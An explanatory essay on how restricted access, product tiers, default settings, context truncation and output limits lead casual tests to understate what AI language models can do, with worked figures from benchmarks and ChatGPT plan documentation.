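# How restricted access and casual testing skew public estimates of AI capability

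## What does it mean to say that an AI system can or cannot do a task?

Claims about what AI can do mostly rest on tests. A tester gives a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) a set of tasks, grades the answers and reports a score. The score depends on the model, but also on which version of it the tester could access, how the tester worded the task, which tools the model had and how much computation it could use before answering. Readers often treat the score as a fact about the model alone.

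Arithmetic with long numbers is a simple example. Someone who types a long multiplication into a free chat window and gets an instant reply may well see a wrong answer. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got 14.2% of multiplications right to fifteen significant digits with minimal reasoning before the answer, and 97.8% with maximal reasoning.

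Tools have a similar effect. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several models on adding pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long, with 100 pairs at each length. Most models already made errors at 20 digits, and as the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution switched on, which usually wrote a short Python script and ran it. Without code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed like the rest. The paper concludes that current training does not teach models to add accurately. That is a sensible reading if the question is what the network itself has learned, but a user who only needs the sum can get it by switching on code execution.

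### Terms

A model's capability is what it can do under a stated setup and budget, which may differ from what it did in one test. The configuration is everything about a test except the model: the prompt, tools, reasoning setting, budget, number of attempts and scoring. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, computation or further training to bring out what a model can do.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
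| Token | The unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word |
| Context window | The most text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, its own reply included |
| Reasoning effort | A setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers |
| Inference compute | The computation a model uses while it answers, which testers often count in tokens |
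| Scaffold | The software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps |
| Tier | A level of access or a size of model within one company's range, such as free or paid, small or flagship |
| API | The programming interface through which developers and testers call a model directly, outside the chat app |
| Frontier model | The most capable model publicly available at a given date, unless the word "unreleased" comes with it |
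| Black-box access | The ability to send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more |
| Structured access | Controlled access that gives outsiders more than the public gets without handing over the model |

The line between a model and its configuration is partly a matter of convention. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function that its parameters compute. They treat hidden instructions, content filters and the method of choosing each next word as background conditions. On this view, someone who uses a commercial chat app is testing the model together with these conditions, most of which they cannot see. Further training is harder to classify. Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a new one, but they allow that if very little retraining brings out an ability, the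 original probably had it already.

### Three questions in one test

A model's best performance, the results a typical user gets, and what the model does reliably can easily differ, so one test may not measure all three, though people often expect it to. A government worried about misuse needs to know the best performance, since a determined group will put work into getting it, while a school choosing software needs to know what its pupils will see.

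The developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people assume. Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed that the free voice mode fumbles simple questions while OpenAI's best paid coding model works for an hour at a stretch. A video of the voice mode failing is good evidence about the voice mode but has no bearing on the coding model.

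A model that can do a task may not do it reliably. If it succeeds on half of its attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries but almost never all ten times, so one tester can report that it does the task and another that it shouldn't be left unattended. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) covers 24 months of model releases and finds that overall reliability improved only slightly, and less than accuracy did. On GAIA, one of its two test suites, reliability barely changed. Larger models were often less consistent from run to run than smaller ones.

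Some tasks require more reliability than others before we can say a model is capable of them. As Harding and Sharadin point out, a model that produces hate speech even once may be cause for concern, but nobody would call someone a forgery expert because of one lucky guess. They also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. For example, a novice programmer might be able to write malware with the help of a model that could not write it alone.

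### Why a failure proves less than a success

A correct answer normally shows that the model can produce it, while a wrong answer shows only that this configuration did not. In July 2020, soon after outsiders began to experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) wrote that "sampling", or drawing outputs from the model, "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern reported that, in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, a different prompt and settings eventually worked. In a longer essay, Gwern compared this to testing a child's intelligence. A child can easily fail because of fright or boredom but will rarely do brilliantly by accident, so a competent examiner deals with the fright and boredom before interpreting the score.

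Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains it for readers who study machines. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense. Infants drop their toys, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which objects float unsupported, which suggests that they know something about gravity and drop toys because their hands are clumsy.

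Sometimes a subject still fails after researchers adjust the test to its limitations. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone describes a parallel among machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance, though they easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched. Firestone considered other explanations, such as poor eyesight or a restricted choice of answers, found that none applied, and concluded that the failure was a real limit of those networks. This seems the right way to treat a negative result, because a failure is stronger evidence of inability when the tester has removed more of the plausible obstacles. Someone who tries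 a single prompt and sees it fail has not removed any of them.

ARC Evals, an evaluation group later renamed METR, turned the idea into a procedure in its guidelines on elicitation. Testers should find and fix "spurious" failures, such as when software cuts off the instructions, or when the model refuses the task or submits an unchecked answer with plenty of its budget left. Failures with no obvious fix, such as muddled reasoning about a tricky technical concept, count as "real". Some failures fall in between. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but training it to hurry could make it worse at other tasks. The group called its categories informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

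*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) includes a clear example of spurious failure. Eleven models each received the same prompt twice, once with a deliberately tight cap of 1,500 tokens and once with 8,000, and had to answer in a structured data format. Eight of the eleven hit the lower cap and returned invalid answers. With 8,000 tokens, all eleven answers were valid.

Successes need checking as well. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but it is not evidence that the model can add. A model that has memorised the answers to a test can similarly get them right without being able to do the task. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a related point about a prompt that seemed to fix one of GPT-3's faults by getting it to dismiss nonsense questions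 with "Yo be real". Davis tried a version of the prompt, with three worked examples and the option of answering "I don't know", on sensible questions. GPT-3 dismissed three of these questions as nonsense and answered "I don't know" to several easy ones. Telling sense from nonsense requires getting both kinds of question right, so a prompt that works on the questions GPT-3 previously failed is not enough to show that it can do so.

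### What a score assumes

Harding and Sharadin build their definition around such cases. Roughly, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They use "tries" in a minimal sense, so an output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. A tester runs the model under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and measures the success rate among the rest. The tester would discard the reply of 57, and would also discard a refusal. On this account, safety training mostly makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks and leaves the capability in place. A perfect content filter would remove the ability from the product but not from the underlying model.

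Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a known difficulty with definitions of this form. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt the task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest a fix from the literature on human abilities, which requires that some action actually open to the model would lead to success. The problem is remote in practice because no tester can try every prompt to confirm that a model has reached this state.

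Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a score is never a direct measurement. It takes assumptions to get from a percentage of right answers to a statement about capability, and most testers leave them unsaid. The usual practice of averaging comes from classical test theory, which educational testers developed for people. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, and with enough questions the errors cancel. Jo and Wilson object that models do not err in this way, and propose a longer sum for each question:

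observed score = true score + shift from phrasing + shift from settings + shift from context + random error

Adding questions shrinks only the last term's contribution. If a tester writes every question in one style and runs them all at one setting, the other shifts remain in the average. The choice of theory also matters, even with the same data. Jo and Wilson scored seven small open models by simple accuracy and again by item response theory, which accounts for the difficulty of each question. One model had equal accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. Jo and Wilson accept the use of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as quick tools for improving products, which some engineers would say requires no theory. They object when someone quotes the score as a fact about what AI can do.

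### Capability at a stated budget

The elicitation gap puts a number on the shortfall. Let s(m, c) be the score of model m in configuration c, averaged over many runs of a fixed task. The capability of the model at budget b is the highest score it reaches in any configuration that costs no more than b:

C(m, b) = max s(m, c), over all c with cost(c) ≤ b

If the tester used configuration c₀, also within the budget, then

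elicitation gap = C(m, b) − s(m, c₀)

Testers have to keep the scoring rule fixed when finding the maximum, or they could raise a model's capability by marking generously. They also have to exclude prompts that give the answer away. For GPT-5 and multiplication, with a budget that covers maximal reasoning, the gap between the maximum and the score at the minimal setting is at least 97.8 − 14.2 = 83.6 percentage points. It may be larger, since nobody has tried every configuration, although the best of many noisy scores also tends to be too high. A capability claim that doesn't say how the testers elicited the capability is, in the words of *Frontier Lag* (2026), "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

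The definition fails if it doesn't limit the number of attempts and the effort spent sorting through them. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model that picks every token at random, whatever the question. Given unlimited attempts and someone to pick out the good ones, it would eventually produce any text, but no one would call it capable. Less extreme cases occur in practice. Gwern read 50 to 100 poems by GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to find one worth keeping, and about five by GPT-3. Both models "can write a good poem", but they differ in how many drafts someone has to read to find one.

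The relevant budget depends on the reader. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, recommend reporting capability as a curve over inference compute. The high-compute end indicates what a well-funded group could achieve, and the low-compute end what almost anyone could. By the definition above, C(m, b) never falls as b grows, because a larger budget still permits every configuration that a smaller one does. A single configuration can still do worse with more compute, and McFadyen and colleagues cite work in which longer runs hurt performance. They also recommend matched budgets for comparisons between generations of models. Matched budgets need not mean identical prompts, and Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best.

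### What twenty failures show

Suppose a tester runs a model 20 times on a task in one configuration and it never succeeds. If the trials are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.14. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of trials, gives 0.15. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate in this configuration is below about 15%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 trials without a success. This calculation assumes independent trials, so if a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, repeating the prompt counts as only one trial. A single success is also weak evidence about the rate, since one success in one trial rules out only rates below 5% at the same confidence.

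The 20 failures put a bound on the success rate only for the configuration tested. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning got 6.6% of divisions right. At that rate, about one in four testers who each tried 20 divisions would see no correct answer. Those testers could correctly report a success rate below 15% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but that bound would not apply to GPT-5 with maximal reasoning, which got 91.4% of the divisions right.

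## Which model did the tester actually use?

A bound on the success rate of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is useful only to testers who know they used that model and setting, which can be hard to tell in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI offers several models of very different strength under the ChatGPT name, and which one answers depends on the user's plan, the open tab, the menu option they chose and sometimes how much they have used the app that week.

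### ChatGPT's plans in autumn 2026

OpenAI gives the models in a generation their own names. In the GPT-5.6 family, Luna is the fastest and cheapest, Terra sits in the middle and Sol is for complex work. GPT-6 added a stronger model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late October 2026, users of the Chat tab got the following:

| Plan | Model for an ordinary question | Strongest option in the Chat tab |
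|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna with the "Think" button |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol at High effort |
| Pro | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra at Pro effort |
| Business and Enterprise | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra at Pro effort, if the workspace allows it |

Free users who select Think for a harder question get more reasoning from the same small model. Go is a paid plan, so someone who pays for ChatGPT may still have tested Luna. Plus subscribers could use Astra in Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT meant for longer tasks and for programming, but not in an ordinary chat. The menu doesn't make this obvious, because it lists Sol simply as "GPT-6". Two people can truthfully say they asked GPT-6 when one used Sol with an instant reply and the other used Astra at Pro effort.

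OpenAI's documents conflict on which model free users get. The 7 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna as the model for Free and Go users from the next day, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the same in *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026). Yet the help page, which already covers a model released on 26 October, still lists GPT-5.6 Luna for these users, as does OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. Perhaps OpenAI delayed the change or forgot to update the two pages. A free user at the end of October could be fairly sure of having used a Luna model, but couldn't tell whether it was GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna.

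On 23 November, OpenAI began giving Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers a version of GPT-6.2 Sol in the Chat tab, Europa Press reported in *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026). The listed plans did not include Free or Go.

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their strongest models for paying customers. In May 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.7 behind a paywall, according to NDTV's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT a smarter, sharper default model, free for everyone*. OpenAI was then restricting GPT-5.5 to paying customers, while everyone got a different model called GPT-5.5 Instant. Because the names were so similar, a free ChatGPT user could easily believe they had tried GPT-5.5, whereas someone on Anthropic's free plan could see that they had not tried Opus.

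Cost explains much of the arrangement. *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis, which runs the same set of tests on many models, put the average cost of a test task at 46 cents for Astra and one cent for Luna, both at low reasoning effort. Free users have unlimited everyday text chats, which would be expensive to provide with Astra.

### How large the difference is

Artificial Analysis combines its tests into a single index. On version 4.3, in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Luna*, Astra scored 53 and Luna 38 when both ran at maximum reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol fell between them at 47, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. The older comparison used version 4.1.1, on which the gap between Astra and Luna at maximum effort was 9 points instead of 15. The two versions look more alike at lower effort:

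| Reasoning effort | Astra, v4.3 | Luna, v4.3 | Gap | Astra, v4.1.1 | Luna, v4.1.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 53 | 38 | 15 | 61 | 52 | 9 |
| Extra high | 53 | 35 | 18 | 61 | 50 | 11 |
| High | 51 | 33 | 18 | 60 | 47 | 13 |
| Medium | 50 | 26 | 24 | 59 | 39 | 20 |
| Low | 46 | 22 | 24 | 57 | 34 | 23 |
| No reasoning | 45 | 17 | 28 | 55 | 27 | 28 |

Between the two versions of the index, Artificial Analysis dropped two tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It added three others and replaced two more with newer editions. At maximum effort, Astra's score fell 8 points and Luna's fell 14, probably because the new mix is harder and lets a strong model score further above a weaker one, though the totals alone can't confirm that. Whatever the reason, the gap between two models depends partly on the choice of tests, and a point on the index is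 not a percentage of anything a user would recognise.

Free chats do not run at maximum effort. Their default is Instant, OpenAI's setting for fast replies, and the plan excludes the settings from Medium upwards. Think gives Luna more time, but OpenAI does not say how much. If Instant behaves roughly like the "no reasoning" row, a free user with a quick question is getting a model that scores 17 on version 4.3, where Astra's best score is 53. That makes a difference of 36 points, which splits into two parts:

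(Astra at maximum − Luna at maximum) + (Luna at maximum − Luna without reasoning) = 15 + 21 = 36

The second part is an elicitation gap as defined earlier, because only the configuration changes, not the model. The first part isn't one, because the stronger model isn't available on the free plan and no prompt or setting there would recover the difference. The split also depends on the order of the steps. Someone who first switches from Luna to Astra without reasoning gains 28 points, and then only 8 more from raising Astra's effort. On version 4.1.1 the total is 34, so the two versions differ much less on the gap between a casual free test and the best result than on the gap between the models at their best.

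When OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a slider for reasoning effort in August 2026, The Decoder, in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*, doubted that it would help much, because choosing the right model probably mattered far more than choosing among five levels of effort. That looks right for Astra, which even with no reasoning beats Luna at maximum effort on both versions of the index. But users restricted to Luna can't choose another model, and raising Luna's effort level can more than double its score on version 4.3.

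The numbers are only an approximate guide to the app. Artificial Analysis tests models through the API, where the effort settings may not match those in ChatGPT. Plans can also differ in things such as how much text a chat can hold.

### Defaults and routing

Most people leave software on its default settings, and The Decoder noted that users largely ignored ChatGPT's model switcher. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day. Only 7% of Plus subscribers did, although they could pick one from a menu.

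GPT-5 came with a router, software that sends each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Soon after the launch, the share of people who used reasoning on a given day had risen to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers. This large increase happened mainly because people no longer had to ask for reasoning. Even so, 93% of free users and 76% of Plus subscribers saw no reasoning on a given day, so their impressions of GPT-5 came from its weaker, faster model. On the long multiplications described earlier, reasoning takes a model from usually wrong to almost always right.

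The router also created a new way for GPT-5 to look worse than it was. It broke around the launch in August 2025, and for part of a day ChatGPT failed to pass hard questions to the reasoning model. Altman acknowledged that GPT-5 had seemed much less intelligent as a result. People who posted the new model's mistakes during those hours were reporting real outputs, but the app didn't show them that the stronger model was missing. Many of them were also testing when public interest was highest and first impressions spread most widely.

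OpenAI later withdrew the router for most users. On 14 September 2026 it also ended automatic switching from Instant to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to the OpenAI release notes, so they now have to select more thinking themselves. Business customers kept a setting that lets ChatGPT reason more while Instant is selected. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety purposes, which may affect tests on sensitive subjects. ChatGPT may therefore have handled the same question quite differently in August 2025, early 2026 and October 2026, and the date of a chat can be as important as the name of the model.

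Usage limits can also change the model. According to OpenAI's help page, a subscriber on the $200 Pro plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, the option that runs on Astra, is automatically switched to GPT-5.6 at Medium effort. Subscribers who use up their allowance for the other thinking levels may also continue with another model. A careful tester who pays for the best plan and works through a long list of questions could therefore get answers from two model generations in one spreadsheet. Noting the model beside each answer, not just once at the top, would show the switch.

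### Karpathy's two explanations

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy gave two reasons why people hold such different views of what AI can do. First, they had used different tiers at different times. Second, recent progress had concentrated in technical work such as programming, so even someone with the best subscription might see little of it in ordinary conversation.

His example of the free voice mode, which runs an older and weaker model, fits the first reason best. A person who hears fluent, clever replies in voice mode has little reason to suspect that the same app's text mode uses a model a generation or more ahead.

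That explanation is now partly out of date. According to the release notes, from 9 September 2026 ChatGPT's voice mode could use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or reason through harder questions. Users choose the model and effort with the same controls as in text chat, within the limits of their plan. OpenAI also updated the speech model in October. A clip of voice mode failing in April is therefore poor evidence of how it performed in November.

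Tiers still matter there, and not every change was an improvement for every user. The September update moved Go subscribers from the full speech model, GPT-Live-1, to a mini version, while Plus subscribers kept the full one for up to three hours a day. Until then, Plus and Pro subscribers had dropped to the mini version after reaching a limit, so a long conversation in an earlier test could change models partway through. In August, OpenAI had made Luna the default for free text chat, which The Decoder summed up as more chats but a weaker model. An old test, even a failed one, may therefore overestimate what a particular plan can do now.

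Karpathy's second reason is harder to test with an index, but OpenAI's release schedule gives it some support. GPT-6 Sol reached Work and Codex on 22 September 2026 and the Chat tab on 7 October. A week before the Chat release, Work and Codex were already getting GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI described as better at programming, operating a computer and professional work. Programs can be run and checked, so it is easier to train a model to write them than to give good advice, and companies pay well for them. A subscriber who used only the Chat tab that autumn had an older model than a programmer using Codex on the same plan.

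If a sceptic is unimpressed because of the tier they used, a better subscription should change their mind. If the reason is the kind of task they tried, they could pay $200 a month, ask for restaurant tips and a birthday poem, and reasonably conclude that not much has happened since last year. That conclusion would be right for the poem, but it would be a mistake to extend it to software, which they never tried. Similarly, a programmer impressed by Codex has learned little about how well the same company's free app answers a medical question.

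### When the same name means a different model

Even the exact name in the menu may not identify the model. In August 2026 OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, this version was for everyday chats and would be available only in the Chat tab, while GPT-5.6 Sol in Work and Codex stayed the same. Because two models then shared one name, an API benchmark score for GPT-5.6 Sol does not describe the version people were chatting with, and a failure in chat does not count directly against the version programmers used. In November, the Chat tab received a version of GPT-6.2 Sol that OpenAI had also optimised for everyday conversation.

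The model can also change without the tester changing any settings. Before October, the menu had an option called "Latest". When GPT-6 arrived, OpenAI moved everyone who had selected "Latest" to the new model at the same effort level, while users who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol by name kept it. Two colleagues who were both using GPT-5.6 Sol in September, one through "Latest" and one by name, would therefore have been using different models a few weeks later. If the first colleague had run half of a set of questions before the change and half after it, the average score would have mixed results from two models and would not be a valid score for either.

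A higher version number also doesn't guarantee a better model. 凤凰网 reported that some developers found GPT-6 Sol worse overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the two had similar scores on a general ranking. It placed GPT-6 Luna behind two inexpensive rivals, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, in the same ranking. Developers' complaints in the first days after a release are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that a tester who used the newer model used a stronger one.

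Developers who call a model through the API can avoid much of this confusion because they name the model in each request. OpenAI offers Sol, Terra and Luna of the GPT-5.6 family there, including the two that users of an ordinary chat cannot select. The API is usually the better place to test what a model can do. To learn what the public experiences, testers need to use the app, because nearly all of the public uses it, with its defaults, limits and special versions. A school that wants to know what its pupils will see should test the plan they will have, with their settings, and expect to repeat the test when the model changes.

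Repeating an old test is sometimes impossible. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 Sol from the Chat tab, Work and Codex on 23 December 2026, according to *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.2 Sol登陆ChatGPT，GPT-5.6系列将于12月23日退役* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 新浪网. The company usually retires models two generations behind to free computing power for newer ones. By then, the chat version of GPT-5.6 Sol will have been available for less than five months. It is offered only in the Chat tab, so after its removal nobody outside OpenAI will be able to check claims about what it could or could not do.

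## What happens when the input or the answer is cut short?

A tester who knows which model answered still needs to know how much of the material reached it. *You don't need long context* (2026) notes that the service running a model can narrow its context window, so the limit depends on the product as well as the model. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 1,050,000 tokens through the API but only 27,000 from free ChatGPT users, according to *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026), a guide from AI Toolbox, a company that sells add-ons for ChatGPT.

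### What an app does with too much text

When a conversation outgrows the window, the app can drop the oldest messages, replace them with a summary or refuse to continue. AI Toolbox reports that ChatGPT usually drops the oldest messages without notice. The dropped messages stay on the screen, so a user can scroll up to an instruction that the model no longer receives and conclude that the model ignored it. AI Toolbox sells a tool that carries a full chat over into a new one, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

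OpenAI describes the other two responses in its FAQ for free users. ChatGPT may show the notice "Context window full" and accept no more messages in that chat, and it sometimes offers to continue in a new chat from a summary. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out an earlier instruction or the user's exact wording, so users who continue know that a summary has replaced the conversation but not which details are missing.

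*IntraGuard* (2026), a paper about reviewers who hand scientific papers to chatbots, says that when a user uploads a PDF, the app usually extracts the text, cuts the end off if it is too long, divides the rest into chunks of a few paragraphs and sends the model the chunks that best match the question. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* similarly warns toxicologists that chat tools score the sections of an uploaded document and pass on a selection. This kind of search, called retrieval, works well for a question like "what was the dose in the second trial?" but badly for "does this report contradict itself?", because no single passage matches the second question. An attached file looks the same on the screen whether the model received all of it or only a few paragraphs.

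### ChatGPT's windows by plan

OpenAI's documents conflict on the size of the window, as they do on the free model. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed 27K tokens for free instant chats, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from the same month, listed 16K. AI Toolbox copied a fuller set of figures from OpenAI's plan table on 9 September:

| Plan | Instant, help page, June 2026 | Instant, plan table, September 2026 | Reasoning, plan table, September 2026 |
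|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 16K | 27K | Varies |
| Go | Not listed | 54K | 256K |
| Plus and Business | 32K | 54K | 256K |
| Pro | 128K | 128K | 400K |
| Enterprise | 128K | 128K | 256K |

For both Free and Plus, the larger context window figure is exactly 27/16 of the smaller one. OpenAI may have enlarged both windows together without updating the help page, but that is a guess. In early December, OpenAI's help page on current models listed no context windows.

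The reasoning windows are more limited than their sizes suggest. In June, half of the 256K window was reserved for the model's output, which left 128K for input. Users got this larger window only if they selected Thinking themselves, not if ChatGPT switched them to it automatically.

Other companies' limits vary just as much. In April 2026, SubChoice's *context window guide*, a comparison of subscriptions, listed 200K tokens for Claude's Pro and Max plans and up to 1M for Google AI Pro. It found no published figure for free Claude users.

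### A 60-page report in a 27K window

Suppose a tester gives free ChatGPT a 60-page report of 30,000 words, which is about 40,000 tokens. If the app sets aside 2,000 tokens for the reply, the share of the report that fits is

(27,000 − 2,000) / 40,000 = 62.5%

If the app keeps the beginning, the model receives only the text up to the middle of page 38. Suppose the tester asks 20 questions spread evenly through the report. A model that reads perfectly would get 12 or 13 right, and the tester might report that it misreads a third of a long document. If all the questions were about the recommendations on the last few pages, it would get none right. A model that guesses when it can't find a passage would also seem to have invented the report's conclusions.

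Sorting the wrong answers by page number helps distinguish truncated input from weak reading. Truncation produces good answers up to some page and bad ones after it, whereas weak reading scatters the errors or makes them gradually more common. Asking the model to quote the document's last sentence is a quicker check, though a retrieval system might find that sentence and still miss most of the document.

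The share of the report that fits is probably well below 62.5%. OpenAI estimates that the free window has room for only about 12 pages of input, a fifth of this report, because system instructions, tools, saved memories and the model's own reasoning use the same space. The Plus plan's 54K tokens should hold the whole report, but OpenAI estimates room for about 40 pages, so a subscriber who leaves ChatGPT on Instant could lose a third of it.

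### Missing text or weak reading?

A low score on long documents can come from lost text, weak reading or both. Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026) measured enough to tell the two causes apart in an Amazon study, *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*. They sent whole PDFs to Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's API, with 2,325 questions about documents of 51 to 149 pages. Accuracy fell from 57.4% on documents of 50–75 pages to 14.8% on those of 125–150 pages, which makes the model look unable to read long documents.

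Most of the fall came from requests that failed. Above a certain size the API returned no answer, and Ak and colleagues scored those questions as zero. The failure rate rose from 8% for the shortest group to 68% for the longest. Among requests that went through, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 46.7%. The overall score is the product of the two parts:

- 50–75 pages: 0.92 × 62.4 ≈ 57.4%
- 125–150 pages: 0.32 × 46.7 ≈ 14.9%

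If the failure rate had stayed at 8%, accuracy on the longest documents would have been about 43%. Failed requests therefore account for at least 28 of the 42.6 points lost, or 37 if the calculation changes the failure rate first. The API also reduced the resolution of page images in long files, so not all of the remaining loss is due to the model reading poorly.

Ak and colleagues also gave the same model tools to search the document and open pages. It then scored 65.7% on the shortest group and 66.3% on the longest, so length alone didn't lower its score. But splitting the long PDFs into pieces below the size limit and combining the answers recovered none of the lost accuracy. Giving the model every page was apparently not enough, and it did much better when it could look for the right ones.

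In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) tested the effect of lost text more directly by shortening the same prompts in two ways. One of the benchmarks, BABILong, scatters simple facts about people and objects through long passages from books. When Arjmandi cut text blindly from the middle until a quarter of the prompt remained, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.92 to 0.31. When the cuts removed only the irrelevant book text, the score went from 0.93 to 0.95. Fewer than 1% of the blindly cut prompts still contained all the facts, so the low score mostly reflected missing evidence.

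When the irrelevant text was removed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.325 to 0.429 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.196 to 0.279, which suggests that the extra text had hindered these two smaller models. The tasks were artificial and had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how models perform with a million-token window.

A larger context window helps in some tests and hardly at all in others. In *LooGLE v2* (2025), a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 16.04 when given 16K tokens of text and 24.16 when given 128K. In *MemoryDocDataSet* (2026), increasing the window from 4,096 to 60,000 tokens raised the overall score only from 0.317 to 0.323, and the score on questions about documents alone fell slightly. A tester who suspects truncation should therefore repeat the question with the missing text restored before blaming the app.

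Published benchmarks can also truncate text. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, cuts overlong documents from the end and reserves part of the context window for the reply, 8,192 tokens for reasoning models. *MÖVE* acknowledges that this penalises models with short windows. If a benchmark doesn't publish its truncation rule, readers can't tell whether a low score is due to a short window.

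### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Limits on the reply can cause the same confusion, as when a cap of 1,500 tokens spoiled the answers of eight models out of eleven in the test described earlier. The best-known dispute about output limits began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

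- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checkers Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding and jumping forwards. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
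- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested a smaller version of R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings. They collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and used a program to check every move. They allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens and gave none of the models any tools.

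On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond some size, which varied by model and puzzle, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model. Near that point the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens, although most were far from their token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help on the two puzzles where Shojaee and colleagues tried it. They suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

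### What 64,000 tokens allow

A written solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens per move, so the length of a complete answer is easy to estimate:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

The limit allows at most 12 disks. Each extra disk doubles the list of moves, so doubling the limit allows only one more disk. The original experiments went beyond 12 disks, where no model could have written out a full solution, however well it reasoned.

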